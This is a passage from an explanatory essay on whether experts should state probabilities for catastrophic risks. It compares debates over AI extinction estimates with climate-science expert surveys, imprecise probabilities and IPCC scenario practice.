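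Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that one-off events can have probabilities, so their dispute with Alexander is about AI in particular. Alexander answers that nobody is completely ignorant about AI. He says most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, but AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He also says that the right probability for someone with no knowledge would be 50%. That can't be right, because such a person would have to give 50% to extinction by 2050 and also 50% to extinction by 2100, which leaves no chance of extinction between those dates. His main point doesn't depend on this claim, since we do know something about AI.

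Forecasters also value numbers because they show how opinions change. In mid-December 2021, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. Over the same weeks, newspapers and politicians variously said that an attack was unlikely, that it was a "distinct possibility" and that it would not happen. Tracking changes could also be useful for AI, even if nobody trusts the starting figures. Suppose Ann puts extinction at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 10%, and then an AI-run cyberattack shuts down a national grid for a day. Ann, who had thought such an attack very unlikely, goes up to 1%. Ben, who had expected one, goes up to 10.2%. The changes show that the attack contradicted Ann's expectations more than Ben's, which would be hidden if both had only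 ever said "non-zero".

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that governments are guessing about a technology's harms and benefits whether they rush it or regulate it. Without a trustworthy model, she would rather have the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She calls the survey's forecasts rough and says they are often a better reason for urgent analysis than for acting on the exact figures. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore averaged forecasts, because averaging doesn't cancel out errors that come from a shared bias. But even if the forecasts are inaccurate, the survey's thousands of answers show that people were wrong when they said nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction.

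Their deepest objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, and in a liberal democracy that explanation can't rest on a controversial belief that reasonable people reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would impose a definite cost on some companies because of a speculative danger. They also worry that officials would put the figures into a cost-benefit calculation, where even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives would seem to justify stopping AI development.

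This is a good reason to demand arguments along with the number, but it only works against policies that have to be justified by an estimate of the risk. People who live near a chemical plant can ask its owners to show that it is safe, and the owners can't reply that the neighbours have no reliable estimate of the chance of an explosion. The two sides disagree about whether AI companies are in the same position as those owners.

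### Errors in both directions

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, starts from a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. Several of the reasons concern the evidence. Researchers have data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within fifty years. titotal warns against taking this seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. AI has caused far fewer deaths, and the systems that worry people don't exist yet. Very small probabilities also have no natural lower limit, whereas someone guessing the population of Tanzania at least knows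 that it isn't 20 billion.

Other arguments against giving a number concern how people arrive at one. In one survey, college graduates put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 2%. When researchers asked the same group again, this time giving examples such as death by lightning and requesting an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. People also defer to one another, so a figure that one prominent thinker made up can become the moderate position. Modesty may lead them to overestimate too. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to give less than 5% to a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is 700 times too high.

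Other errors make estimates too low. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. Multiplying the probabilities of a series of conditions for AI catastrophe can lead to the same mistake. If each of six probabilities is wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 64. People may also avoid evidence that would frighten them, or expect the future to be like the present.

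The unreliability of forecasts is no reason to think that the true risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, including that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and that a high P(doom) can signal membership among people who work on AI safety. They acknowledge that there are also reasons for underestimates, but leave them out because they find them less persuasive and place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, though who bears that burden doesn't affect how large the risk is.

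A reader commenting beneath the essay makes the same objection, asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The essay also contains an estimate of sorts. When Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own threshold for optimism at around 0.015%. The lack of cases, theory and track record counts against LeCun's "below 0.01%" as much as against Hubinger's "over 10%".

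### A range in place of a number

Philosophers and statisticians have developed a theory of imprecise probability, in which a person can give a range instead of a single number or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person's set of probabilities to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion that fits the evidence, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. Someone with a range of 1% to 20% for AI catastrophe is sure that it is less likely than a coin landing heads, but has no view on whether it is more likely than rolling a six (about 17%).

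The theory can distinguish two cases to which Alexander gives the same number. For the fair coin, every committee member says 50%, while for the coin of unknown bias, their answers may range from 0% to 100%. This difference can affect what people choose. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices. A range from 0 to two-thirds fits both if we also assume that people dislike betting on unknown odds.

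The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that refusing to name a figure could come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't justify one, rather than from confusion (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). This is the most charitable reading of Hassabis, and it fits Hinton even better.

Giving a range is still more informative than saying nothing. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the catastrophe happens, and ignore the problem of collecting. Someone whose range is 1% to 20% would buy the ticket for less than £1 and sell it for more than £20, but would do neither at prices in between. Someone who says nothing hasn't told us any price at which they would trade. A range can also shift with evidence. If the first person learns something that is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, Bayes'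 rule raises the 1% to about 5% and the 20% to about 56%. But a range of 0% to 100% doesn't move, because every probability between the ends can be reached from some starting probability. So someone who claims to know nothing at all about the risk, and therefore has that range, can't learn anything from a warning sign. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

### Five policies and a range of 1% to 20%

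Deciding how to act on a range is harder. The usual advice is to choose the option with the best expected value, but the forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* points out that with a range of probabilities, an option has more than one expected value. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several alternative decision rules.

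Suppose a government has five policies to choose from. If it did nothing, a catastrophe would follow with probability p and cause a loss of 1,000 units. Each policy causes a fixed loss of its own and leaves some share of the danger in place. Light regulation causes a loss of 20 units and halves the danger, so its expected loss is 20 + 500p.

| Policy | Cost | Danger left | Expected loss if p = 1% | Expected loss if p = 20% |
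|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100% | 10 | 200 |
| Light regulation | 20 | 50% | 25 | 120 |
| Strict licensing | 52 | 30% | 55 | 112 |
| Pause | 80 | 10% | 81 | 100 |
| Ban | 150 | 0% | 150 | 150 |

The same range can lead to three different policies, depending on which of three respectable rules a government follows. A cautious government would choose the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which is pausing, because 100 is the lowest figure in the last column. A hopeful government that looked only at the best case would carry on. A third rule, made famous by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's expected loss and that of the best policy for the same p. This rule favours light regulation, whose regret is never more than 20, compared with up to 71 for pausing and 100 for carrying on.

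The worst-case and best-case rules also use only one end of the range each. The cautious government would still pause if the lower end rose from 1% to 10%, because it considers only the upper end, 20%.

Other rules don't always select a single policy. E-admissibility keeps every policy that is best for at least one probability in the range. Carrying on is best below 4%, light regulation between 4% and 15%, and a pause above 15%, so the rule keeps all three and doesn't settle which the government should choose. Maximality, a more permissive rule, removes a policy only if some other single policy beats it at every probability in the range. It therefore also keeps strict licensing, which is never the best choice but beats light regulation above 16%, a pause below 14%, and carrying on above about 7%.

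Troffaes gives a reason to prefer the stricter rule, and it applies here. If the government tossed a coin between light regulation and a pause, its expected loss would be 50 + 300p, which is 2 units lower than under strict licensing for every value of p. A policy that does worse than a coin toss is hard to defend, even though no government would make AI policy that way.

The ban fails under all of these rules, because a pause beats it unless p is above 70%, and the range stops at 20%. A government that refused to say anything about p would have to allow for values up to 100%. It couldn't rule out the ban, and if it were cautious, it would have to choose the ban. This is a problem for anyone who recommends silence to protect against drastic policy. If research narrowed the range to between 5% and 12%, both E-admissibility and maximality would leave only light regulation.

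Critics object that someone who uses a range of probabilities instead of a single number can make a foolish series of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone whose range for heads is 0% to 100% may turn down both bets when offered them one at a time, although accepting both would have guaranteed £5. Elga concluded that probabilities should be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers then found a rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga conceded the point, although their rule has odd results in other cases. The objection doesn't seem decisive, since a government can compare whole plans instead of taking each decision separately.

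Single numbers and ranges share another problem. A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a P(doom) already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the disaster. If astronomers were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of a fatal impact would be nearly zero, but they would still need to deflect the asteroids. The invented government avoids this problem by defining p as the risk if it does nothing. In real life that risk is hard to define for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

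### Authority and size

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a bare figure deserves very little deference. Hubinger's job title is a reason to ask for his arguments, but not to adopt his 10% figure, and a government that cited the figure to justify a law would still owe the public an explanation. But a researcher can say "my guess is 10%, and here is why" without asking anyone to defer. A critic who objects even to this would have to show that the public will overrate the number however well it is explained, and that the resulting harm outweighs what people could learn from the number. The coverage of Hubinger's post is some evidence for the first claim, but nobody has shown the second.

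The lack of reference classes doesn't justify the further claim that the size of the risk can't be discussed. People can still put bounds on a risk, as Keynes's underwriters did, or compare it with other dangers, as LeCun did with nuclear war. They can also learn that a reason for confidence was weaker than they had thought.

Gowers describes this last kind of progress. He sorts arguments about extinction into layers, with the thoughts that occur to everyone first at the bottom, then the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now says his arguments were little more than bottom-layer ones, the kind that make people who have studied the subject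 roll their eyes. He has since read Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and hopes to nudge others towards taking the problem more seriously. Someone who had put the risk at 0.01% because machines don't want anything would have to raise that figure if the standard replies are sound, even if nobody could tell them by how much.

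## What happened when climate scientists were asked for the odds of abrupt change?

About twenty years ago, climate scientists were asked for probabilities much as AI researchers are now. Nigel Arnell, a geographer at the University of Southampton, and his colleagues had talked to the people who would have to prepare Europe for an abrupt change in climate. These planners took it for granted that the change would be extreme and wanted to know how likely it was. No scientist had published a sound estimate, although a BBC documentary, *The Big Chill*, had quoted a figure of 50% for one such change. So Arnell's team asked the specialists for estimates, and many of them refused to give any.

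### Thirty-eight invitations

*Eliciting information from experts on the likelihood of rapid climate change* (Arnell, Tompkins and Adger, 2005) describes a survey about two events. One was a collapse of the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water towards Europe. The water cools on its way north-east, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. Enough fresh water from melting ice or extra rain could dilute it until it no longer sank, and Europe might then cool by up to 3°C in little more than a decade. The other was warming faster than projected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. This might happen if thawing permafrost released large amounts of methane.

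According to the project's full report, *Vulnerability to abrupt climate change in Europe* (Arnell, Tompkins and colleagues, 2005), the team emailed 21 experts about the Atlantic circulation and 17 about faster warming, with some people on both lists. They invited only scientists who studied the physical processes or reviewed that research, and left out policymakers and lobbyists. Nine people gave estimates for the circulation and five for faster warming. Another nine replies were refusals. The remaining 15 or 16 invitations (the published counts are out by one) went unanswered despite reminders.

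Of the nine scientists who refused, three objected to the method, including one who had taken part in an earlier exercise and found it unsatisfactory. Two said they weren't experts, one found the questions too difficult, and one did not consider a collapse of the circulation a serious risk. This last scientist clearly had an opinion, and the refusal presumably left a low estimate out of the results.

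The other two refusals came from scientists who wanted the team to use climate models. One of them argued that an estimate made without models would be a guess with "no reliable information content", while an estimate made with them would be less accurate than analysing the models' output directly. This argument overlooks what scientists know about the faults of their models. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* gives that knowledge as a reason to ask experts. In Arnell's survey, for example, three respondents thought that the models made the circulation look more stable than it was, an error that can't be corrected from the models' own output.

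Nobody had yet published a model-based estimate of how likely the circulation was to collapse, though three respondents thought someone should be able to attempt one within "a few years". When the team sent everyone's estimates and reasons round for comment, one respondent thought the modellers were being a "little coy". Another was uncomfortable being one of only nine people in the world assessing the risk, because they did not feel expert enough.

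### "Very low" and 30%

The nine scientists who answered gave widely different answers about the chance that the circulation would collapse by 2100. Six gave single estimates of 5%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 30% and 75%. A seventh gave a range of 5–40%, depending on emissions, and the other two wrote "possible". Kent, the CIA analyst, had wanted to reserve that word for events whose odds nobody can estimate, and the two scientists may have meant it that way.

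Arnell and colleagues wrote in their summary that most experts believed the risk of either event to be "very low (well under 1%)". That describes about half the answers for a collapse by 2020, but none of the figures for 2100. The middle answer for 2100 was between 10% and 25%. Without the table of answers, readers could not have seen this mismatch. A planner who read only the summary would have underestimated the experts' middle answer for 2100 by a factor of at least ten.

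The estimates for faster warming varied even more. Five people put the chance of warming by more than 0.5°C per decade, roughly the top of the IPCC's range, at 1%, 2%, 3%, 20% and 90%. For warming of more than 0.9°C per decade, the answers ranged from zero to 50%. Nobody in either survey changed an estimate after seeing the others, although the highest figures surprised three people. One respondent explained that a revised estimate would no longer be independent.

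The circulation did not collapse by 2020, the first deadline. That is weak evidence against the expert who had given a collapse by then a 10% chance, about as weak as humanity's survival to 2036 would be against Hubinger.

### Respondent 19

A decade before Arnell's survey, the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked 22 people how much economic damage global warming would do (*Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus, 1994). His three scenarios were 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. Eighteen people answered in full, and one, listed as respondent 19, answered in part.

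Respondent 19 had spent his career on the dynamics of the atmosphere. In his explanation, he marvelled that economists could turn one global temperature, "an extremely poor surrogate" for a description of climatic conditions, into a figure for economic losses. The economist Steve Keen, a fierce critic of Nordhaus, quotes him in an article attached to the *Testimony of Chuck Willer* (2023), an environmental campaigner's submission to Oregon's legislature.

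Respondent 19 objected mainly that the question didn't specify how rainfall and storms would change. Three degrees of average warming could bring many different patterns of both, and the damage would depend on which pattern occurred. He might have answered if Nordhaus had specified one, although he was an atmospheric scientist and economic forecasting would still have been outside his field. Most of the other respondents also had reservations but gave numbers.

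Their estimates depended heavily on their profession. For 3°C of warming, the natural scientists expected an average loss of 12.3% of world output, while the economists who did not specialise in the environment expected 0.4%. We don't know whether respondent 19 agreed with the other natural scientists, but if he did, his answer would have raised the survey's headline figure from 3.6% to about 4.1%.

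Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, fed the survey answers into Nordhaus's own model of the economy and the climate, which had originally produced a recommended carbon tax of about $5 per ton. Most of the alternative damage estimates they tried led to a much higher tax. They had to leave out respondent 19, who had declined to complete that part of the survey, so the calculation went ahead without his judgement.

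### A 5% chance of what?

Part of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, which could make it unstable if the floating shelves around it weakened. A complete collapse would raise the world's seas by about 5 metres. Vaughan and Spouge (2002), in *Risk estimation of collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet*, asked a panel from several disciplines about the risk of collapse. Spouge, a risk analyst, said in a press release carried by SpaceNews that he would normally start from past accidents. This was impossible for the ice sheet, so he and Vaughan sought to describe the range of scientific opinion instead.

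The panel thought the ice sheet would most likely survive the next few centuries, but they were uncertain enough to leave a 5% probability of it raising sea level by at least 10 mm a year within 200 years.

The press release reported this as a 5% chance that "collapse will occur in the next 200 years". The panel had given odds on the ice sheet starting to lose ice quickly, but readers of the release could easily think the 5% applied to losing all of it. At 10 mm a year, a 5-metre rise would take 500 years. Defining terms clearly in a survey evidently doesn't prevent a number from being misunderstood when others repeat it, as also happened with Hubinger's deadline.

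### Experts who could give a range

In the most ambitious of these surveys, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues tried to accommodate people who didn't want to give a single figure. They questioned scientists between October 2005 and April 2006 and published the results in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009). A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change has a disproportionate effect. The paper covers five, each defined by its end state. For example, the Greenland tipping point meant an island largely free of ice, and the Atlantic one included a drop of at least 80% in the flow of deep water over the ridge between Greenland and Scotland. Participants gave the chance that each change would be set in motion, or become inevitable, under low, medium and high warming up to 2200.

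The questionnaire first asked experts whether the event was more likely to begin than not. They then crossed out any terms that clearly didn't fit from a list of standard probability phrases, and only after that gave lower and upper limits for the probability. The software checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them later.

Participants chose which events to comment on and could refuse to give a probability for any of them. If they said an event wouldn't be dangerous, they weren't asked for its probability.

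| Event | Willing to give a range | Thought a probability inappropriate | Thought the event not dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation largely shuts down | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Greenland ice sheet melts | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon rainforest dies back | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| El Niño conditions become more persistent | 11 | 3 | 1 |

Kriegler and colleagues report that experts withheld probabilities in 21% of responses, which matches the 17 out of 81 in the last two columns. In seven of those 17, the expert judged that the event wasn't dangerous. Only the other ten, or 12% of all responses, were refusals of the kind Hassabis makes, and in some of those the expert called the event remote. Nine of the 52 participants gave no probabilities at all.

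These refusal rates are low, but they don't show that ranges persuade reluctant people to answer, because people who disliked the whole idea could have ignored the email. Keen says that 193 scientists received an invitation, so only about 22% gave probabilities, compared with 14 answers to Arnell's 38 invitations, or 37%. The team acknowledged that those who were more worried about tipping points may have been keener to take part.

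### Sixteen per cent and fifty-six per cent

A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%, and several were so wide that they expressed almost complete ignorance. To combine the ranges, the team averaged the lower limits and the upper limits separately, using only the answers of the people who knew most about each event. They had no good way to decide whose opinion should count for more, but they didn't think this justified counting everyone equally. So they also let each person's weight vary from zero to twice an equal share, and found the lowest and highest averages that could result.

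Suppose four experts give lower limits of 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%. With equal weights, the average is 25%. The cautious method gives double weight to the two lowest answers and none to the others, so the average falls to 5%. This method is a severe test because it lets a critic discard the more worried half of the panel.

The team then calculated the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. Because one event can affect another, as when meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, they had also asked the experts how much each event would raise or lower the chance of another.

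| Warming above the level in 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, cautious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

For medium and high warming, the upper bounds were all about 100%, so the experts as a group had not ruled out even the highest probabilities. The lower bounds were much more useful. Under high warming, even the cautious method gave a probability above 50% that at least one of the five changes would begin. An earlier economic assessment had assumed that the probability of a catastrophe was 1.2% at 2.5°C of warming and 6.8% at 6°C. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how much economic damage each tipping point would do, but it was enough for Kriegler's team to reject the idea that these were high-impact, low-probability events.

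The lower bounds apply only if the warming happens. For someone who thought there was a 10% chance of more than 4°C, the last row of the table would add 5.6 percentage points to the overall lower bound. The results also depend on which experts chose to take part, but general alarm doesn't explain their answers very well. They gave a lower limit of zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium warming and 10% for high warming, as one would expect if they were thinking about the physics.

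Hinton's position on AI looks much like these results, because he states a lower bound on the risk but no upper bound. Kriegler's survey shows that such an answer can still show people who assumed the risk was tiny that they were wrong.

### Eighteen to fifty-nine centimetres

While Kriegler's team was collecting ranges, the IPCC was deciding what to write about the same ice sheets in its 2007 report. Satellites had recently shown glaciers speeding up in Greenland and West Antarctica. Bamber (2022) notes that the models the IPCC would normally have used had not reproduced these rapid changes, so it had lost confidence in them. The IPCC wrote that "no quantitative information is available" from ice-sheet models on the likelihood that West Antarctica would disintegrate.

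The panel still had to publish projections of sea level. It gave a range of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century, across six emissions scenarios, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. The range allowed for ice to keep flowing into the sea at the rate of 1993–2003 but left out any rapid acceleration. The panel disclosed this omission in the summary for policymakers, both above the table and in the text. It added that the top of the range would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the flow increased in line with temperature, and that it couldn't rule out larger values or provide an upper bound.

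The 59 cm figure looked like the worst case that planners wanted, though anyone who read the whole passage would have known it wasn't a ceiling. Because the 2001 report had gone up to 88 cm, some newspapers and commentators concluded that the IPCC now expected less of a rise, but the middle of the range had hardly moved for any scenario. Even the University of Bristol, announcing a study that tried to fill the gap, wrote that the IPCC "provided figures ranging from 18cm to 59cm", in a sentence that didn't mention the missing ice.

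Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, and three colleagues complained in *Science* later that year that the pursuit of consensus focuses attention on expected outcomes. They said policymakers then anchor on the numbers for those outcomes and lose sight of less certain possibilities. Hansen's guess of a 5-metre rise, in his paper on scientific reticence, was also published in 2007. Readers could choose between 59 cm without rapid ice loss and 5 metres with a great deal of it, but the IPCC did not indicate how likely anything in between was.

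For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer investigated how this had happened by studying the IPCC's documents and interviewing people who had worked on the reports. They found that new observations had made scientists less certain than they were in 2001. But they also blame the way the IPCC selected its authors and how those authors worked together in their writing groups, which made it harder to agree on a range of futures for West Antarctica. Vaughan and Spouge had published an expert estimate five years earlier, but the IPCC's authors did not incorporate it into the range.

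The IPCC declined to give an upper figure for sea-level rise in 2007, but moved towards one in its next two reports. The 2013 report included rapid changes in ice flow and gave a likely range of 52 to 98 cm by 2100 for the highest emissions. It added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the total higher, probably by no more than several tenths of a metre. The 2021 report raised the likely range slightly, to 63–101 cm, and warned that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The IPCC labelled that figure as low confidence and described in a storyline how such a rise might happen.

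### Two surveys of the ice

The 2021 figure was based partly on a revival of expert surveys. Bamber and Aspinall (2013) asked specialists how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. The median estimate was 29 cm, well above what the 2007 report had allowed for, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. The experts gave these estimates even though they were undecided about whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or natural variation.

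Bamber, Aspinall, Oppenheimer, Roger Cooke and one other colleague published a larger exercise in 2019, with 22 experts. The team weighted the experts by their test results, as Cooke's Classical Model requires, a step that Kriegler's team had found impractical. For 2°C of warming, the median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C, the median was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm.

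The two scenarios differ most in their extreme values. A coastal engineer who knew only the medians would plan for 25 cm more in the hotter world, but one who wanted to be 95% safe would need to plan for almost a metre more. A survey that asked for one best guess would not have shown this, nor would a report that left out what its authors could not model.

### What AI researchers don't have

Scientists who refused to answer Arnell could point to climate models as an alternative. The models were improving, and within a few years someone might run them often enough to estimate the odds. An AI researcher would find it harder to justify waiting for a model, since Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on how to model the risks. Waiting has had mixed results even for climate. Bamber points out that conditions at the base of an ice sheet strongly affect how it responds to warming, but are so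 inaccessible that nobody is ever likely to observe them fully.

Climate scientists can also study past cases, because the Atlantic circulation has shut down several times in the last few hundred thousand years. They can't use the frequency of those shutdowns to estimate the odds for this century, because each one followed a flood from huge ice-dammed lakes in North America that no longer exist. But the past cases prove that a shutdown can happen and show roughly what it does to the weather. Nobody has comparable evidence about a society losing control of its machines, so disagreement about AI begins with whether the event is possible.

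Climate science also has the advantage of the IPCC, which uses a fixed scale to link phrases to probabilities. In 2007 it called an abrupt shutdown of the Atlantic circulation this century "very unlikely", which on that scale means a chance of less than 10%. Three of the experts who answered Arnell had put the chance of a collapse by 2100 at 25% or more. The scale didn't settle this disagreement, but it let readers see it. The IPCC also returns to the same questions every few years, which is how it filled the gap in its sea-level range. The International AI Safety Report is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it dates only from 2025 and gives no such probabilities.

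Time may matter more than any of these. Arnell and colleagues concluded that the best response to such uncertain odds was to monitor the oceans, the atmosphere and the ice sheets, because an abrupt change would probably become clear over about a decade. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, about the same length of time.

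## Why were emissions and energy scenarios published without probabilities?

Arnell and Kriegler asked specialists about oceans, ice and forests, but climate projections also depend on how much coal, oil and gas people will burn. A team of IPCC authors declined to give odds on that. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, set out 40 possible paths for greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100, none of which assumed any policy to limit climate change. Six modelling teams built them around four storylines. In the main scenario for the A2 storyline, where regions turn inward and new technology spreads slowly, emissions reach about 30 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2100. In the main scenario for B1, a greener world, they fall to 5.2 billion. The IPCC called all 40 scenarios "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence" and warned readers that none of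 them was a best guess.

Edward Parson and colleagues later reviewed the episode for the US government in *Global-Change Scenarios*. They wrote that the writing team had ruled out probabilities at the start, partly because it had borrowed its storyline method from the oil company Shell. When critics complained, the organisers defended the decision by calling the six main scenarios "equally sound". They denied that this meant equally likely, but never explained what they meant by it.

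### A threshold of 3.5°C

The best-known critic was Stephen Schneider, the Stanford climatologist who had helped put Nordhaus's survey answers into an economic model. He argued in *Nature* in May 2001 that officials could not judge a danger without some idea of its likelihood, and that if experts didn't supply one, people who knew less would make up their own. To show how easily such guesses could go wrong, he combined emissions scenarios with different values for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and counted how many combinations passed 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The share looked like a probability of dangerous warming, but it depended heavily on which scenarios and sensitivities he had included.

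In a hypothetical example, six scenarios with three sensitivities each make 18 combinations, and six of these pass 3.5°C, a share of 33%. If an analyst leaves out the two scenarios with the lowest emissions, neither of which ever passes the threshold, the share rises to six out of 12, or 50%, without any new evidence about the climate.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied on behalf of the scenario team, which Nakicenovic had led, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) summarises their main argument as the claim that social systems differ fundamentally from the systems natural scientists study. Future emissions depend on inventions and laws that don't exist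 yet. Grubler and Nakicenovic also feared that experts would give spurious probabilities for things they didn't know, and that readers would then forget how uncertain the future was.

Schneider replied that natural scientists can't measure the future either, so they too must rely on judgment when they give probabilities for it. That seems right but incomplete. Parson's team points out that forecasters routinely publish probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, which are as social as anything in the scenarios. The team adds that an expert who knows less can give a wider range.

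But his reply leaves a harder problem, because people change what they do after reading forecasts. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, considered this behaviour "largely intractable" for climate prediction. How much it matters depends on the reader. A port manager deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence on world emissions, so she can treat other people's climate policies as one more uncertainty. A group of governments deciding whether to cut emissions can't do the same, because the probability already includes a guess about their own decision. If modellers leave out the highest emissions because they expect strict policies, governments might take the milder forecast as proof that those policies are unnecessary, even though the forecast depends on them. *Global-Change Scenarios* contains a version of this warning, and it is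 a better argument for the scenario team than the claim that social futures have no probabilities.

### Odds inside a storyline

Several researchers looked for a compromise. Jones (2004), in *Incorporating Agency Into Climate Change Risk Assessments*, argued that a probabilistic framework could make room for human choices. Dessai and Hulme suggested combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which are the odds of one thing if another is true. Van Vuuren and colleagues did this for the four storylines of 2000. The plausible range for world economic growth is wide, for example, but it narrows if rapid globalisation is assumed. So they estimated ranges for income, population, oil resources and other inputs within each storyline, and drew random combinations of values from those ranges for 750 runs of an energy model. Without climate policy, total carbon emissions over the century came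 to between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes. Van Vuuren and colleagues gave no odds on the storylines and left readers to decide which one best suited their question.

Nakicenovic also helped to write a fuller defence of doing without agreed probabilities, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines "deep uncertainty" as a situation in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. It proposes starting with a policy, rather than with probabilities as ordinary risk analysis does, and using a computer to search thousands of possible futures for those in which the policy fails. The analyst can then look for cheap ways to prevent those failures, and work out how likely the remaining ones would have to be for another policy to be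 better.

This method still uses probabilities, but people who disagree about how likely a severe outcome is can use the same analysis. Lempert's team admits that it involves a lot of judgment, because analysts choose the models, the range of inputs and the policies. They also say the ordinary method may work better where there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calls the weighting of different futures "a matter of considerable debate". It cites Schneider's argument that officials will invent their own probabilities if experts give none, and the reply that experts' probabilities may misrepresent deep uncertainty.

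### One scenario, one vote

Schneider's prediction about users came true within weeks. The IPCC's 2001 assessment projected warming of 1.4–5.8°C between 1990 and 2100, without saying which parts of that range were more likely. That July, Wigley and Raper tried to estimate those probabilities in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. Because the IPCC had given no likelihoods for its emissions scenarios, they treated the 35 they used as equally likely.

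They divided the plausible values of climate sensitivity into 25 equally probable slices, and used five such slices each for the carbon cycle, the effect of airborne particles and the mixing of heat into the ocean. Running every combination took 109,375 simulations of a simple climate model (35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5). In 90% of them, warming by 2100 was between 1.7 and 4.9°C. Only 0.6% went above 5.8°C, which made the top of the IPCC's range look very unlikely.

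The calculation was careful, but it weighted every scenario equally, so a family's probability depended on how many versions of it the modellers had produced. Of the original forty scenarios, 17 belonged to the A1 family and only six to A2, which made A1 nearly three times as likely as A2. Ten more versions of A2 would have raised the calculated chance of high emissions. Wigley and Raper knew that equal weighting was a weak assumption and said that it needed further investigation. They suspected that the highest scenarios deserved less weight, because some implied so much ozone pollution that governments would probably act against it.

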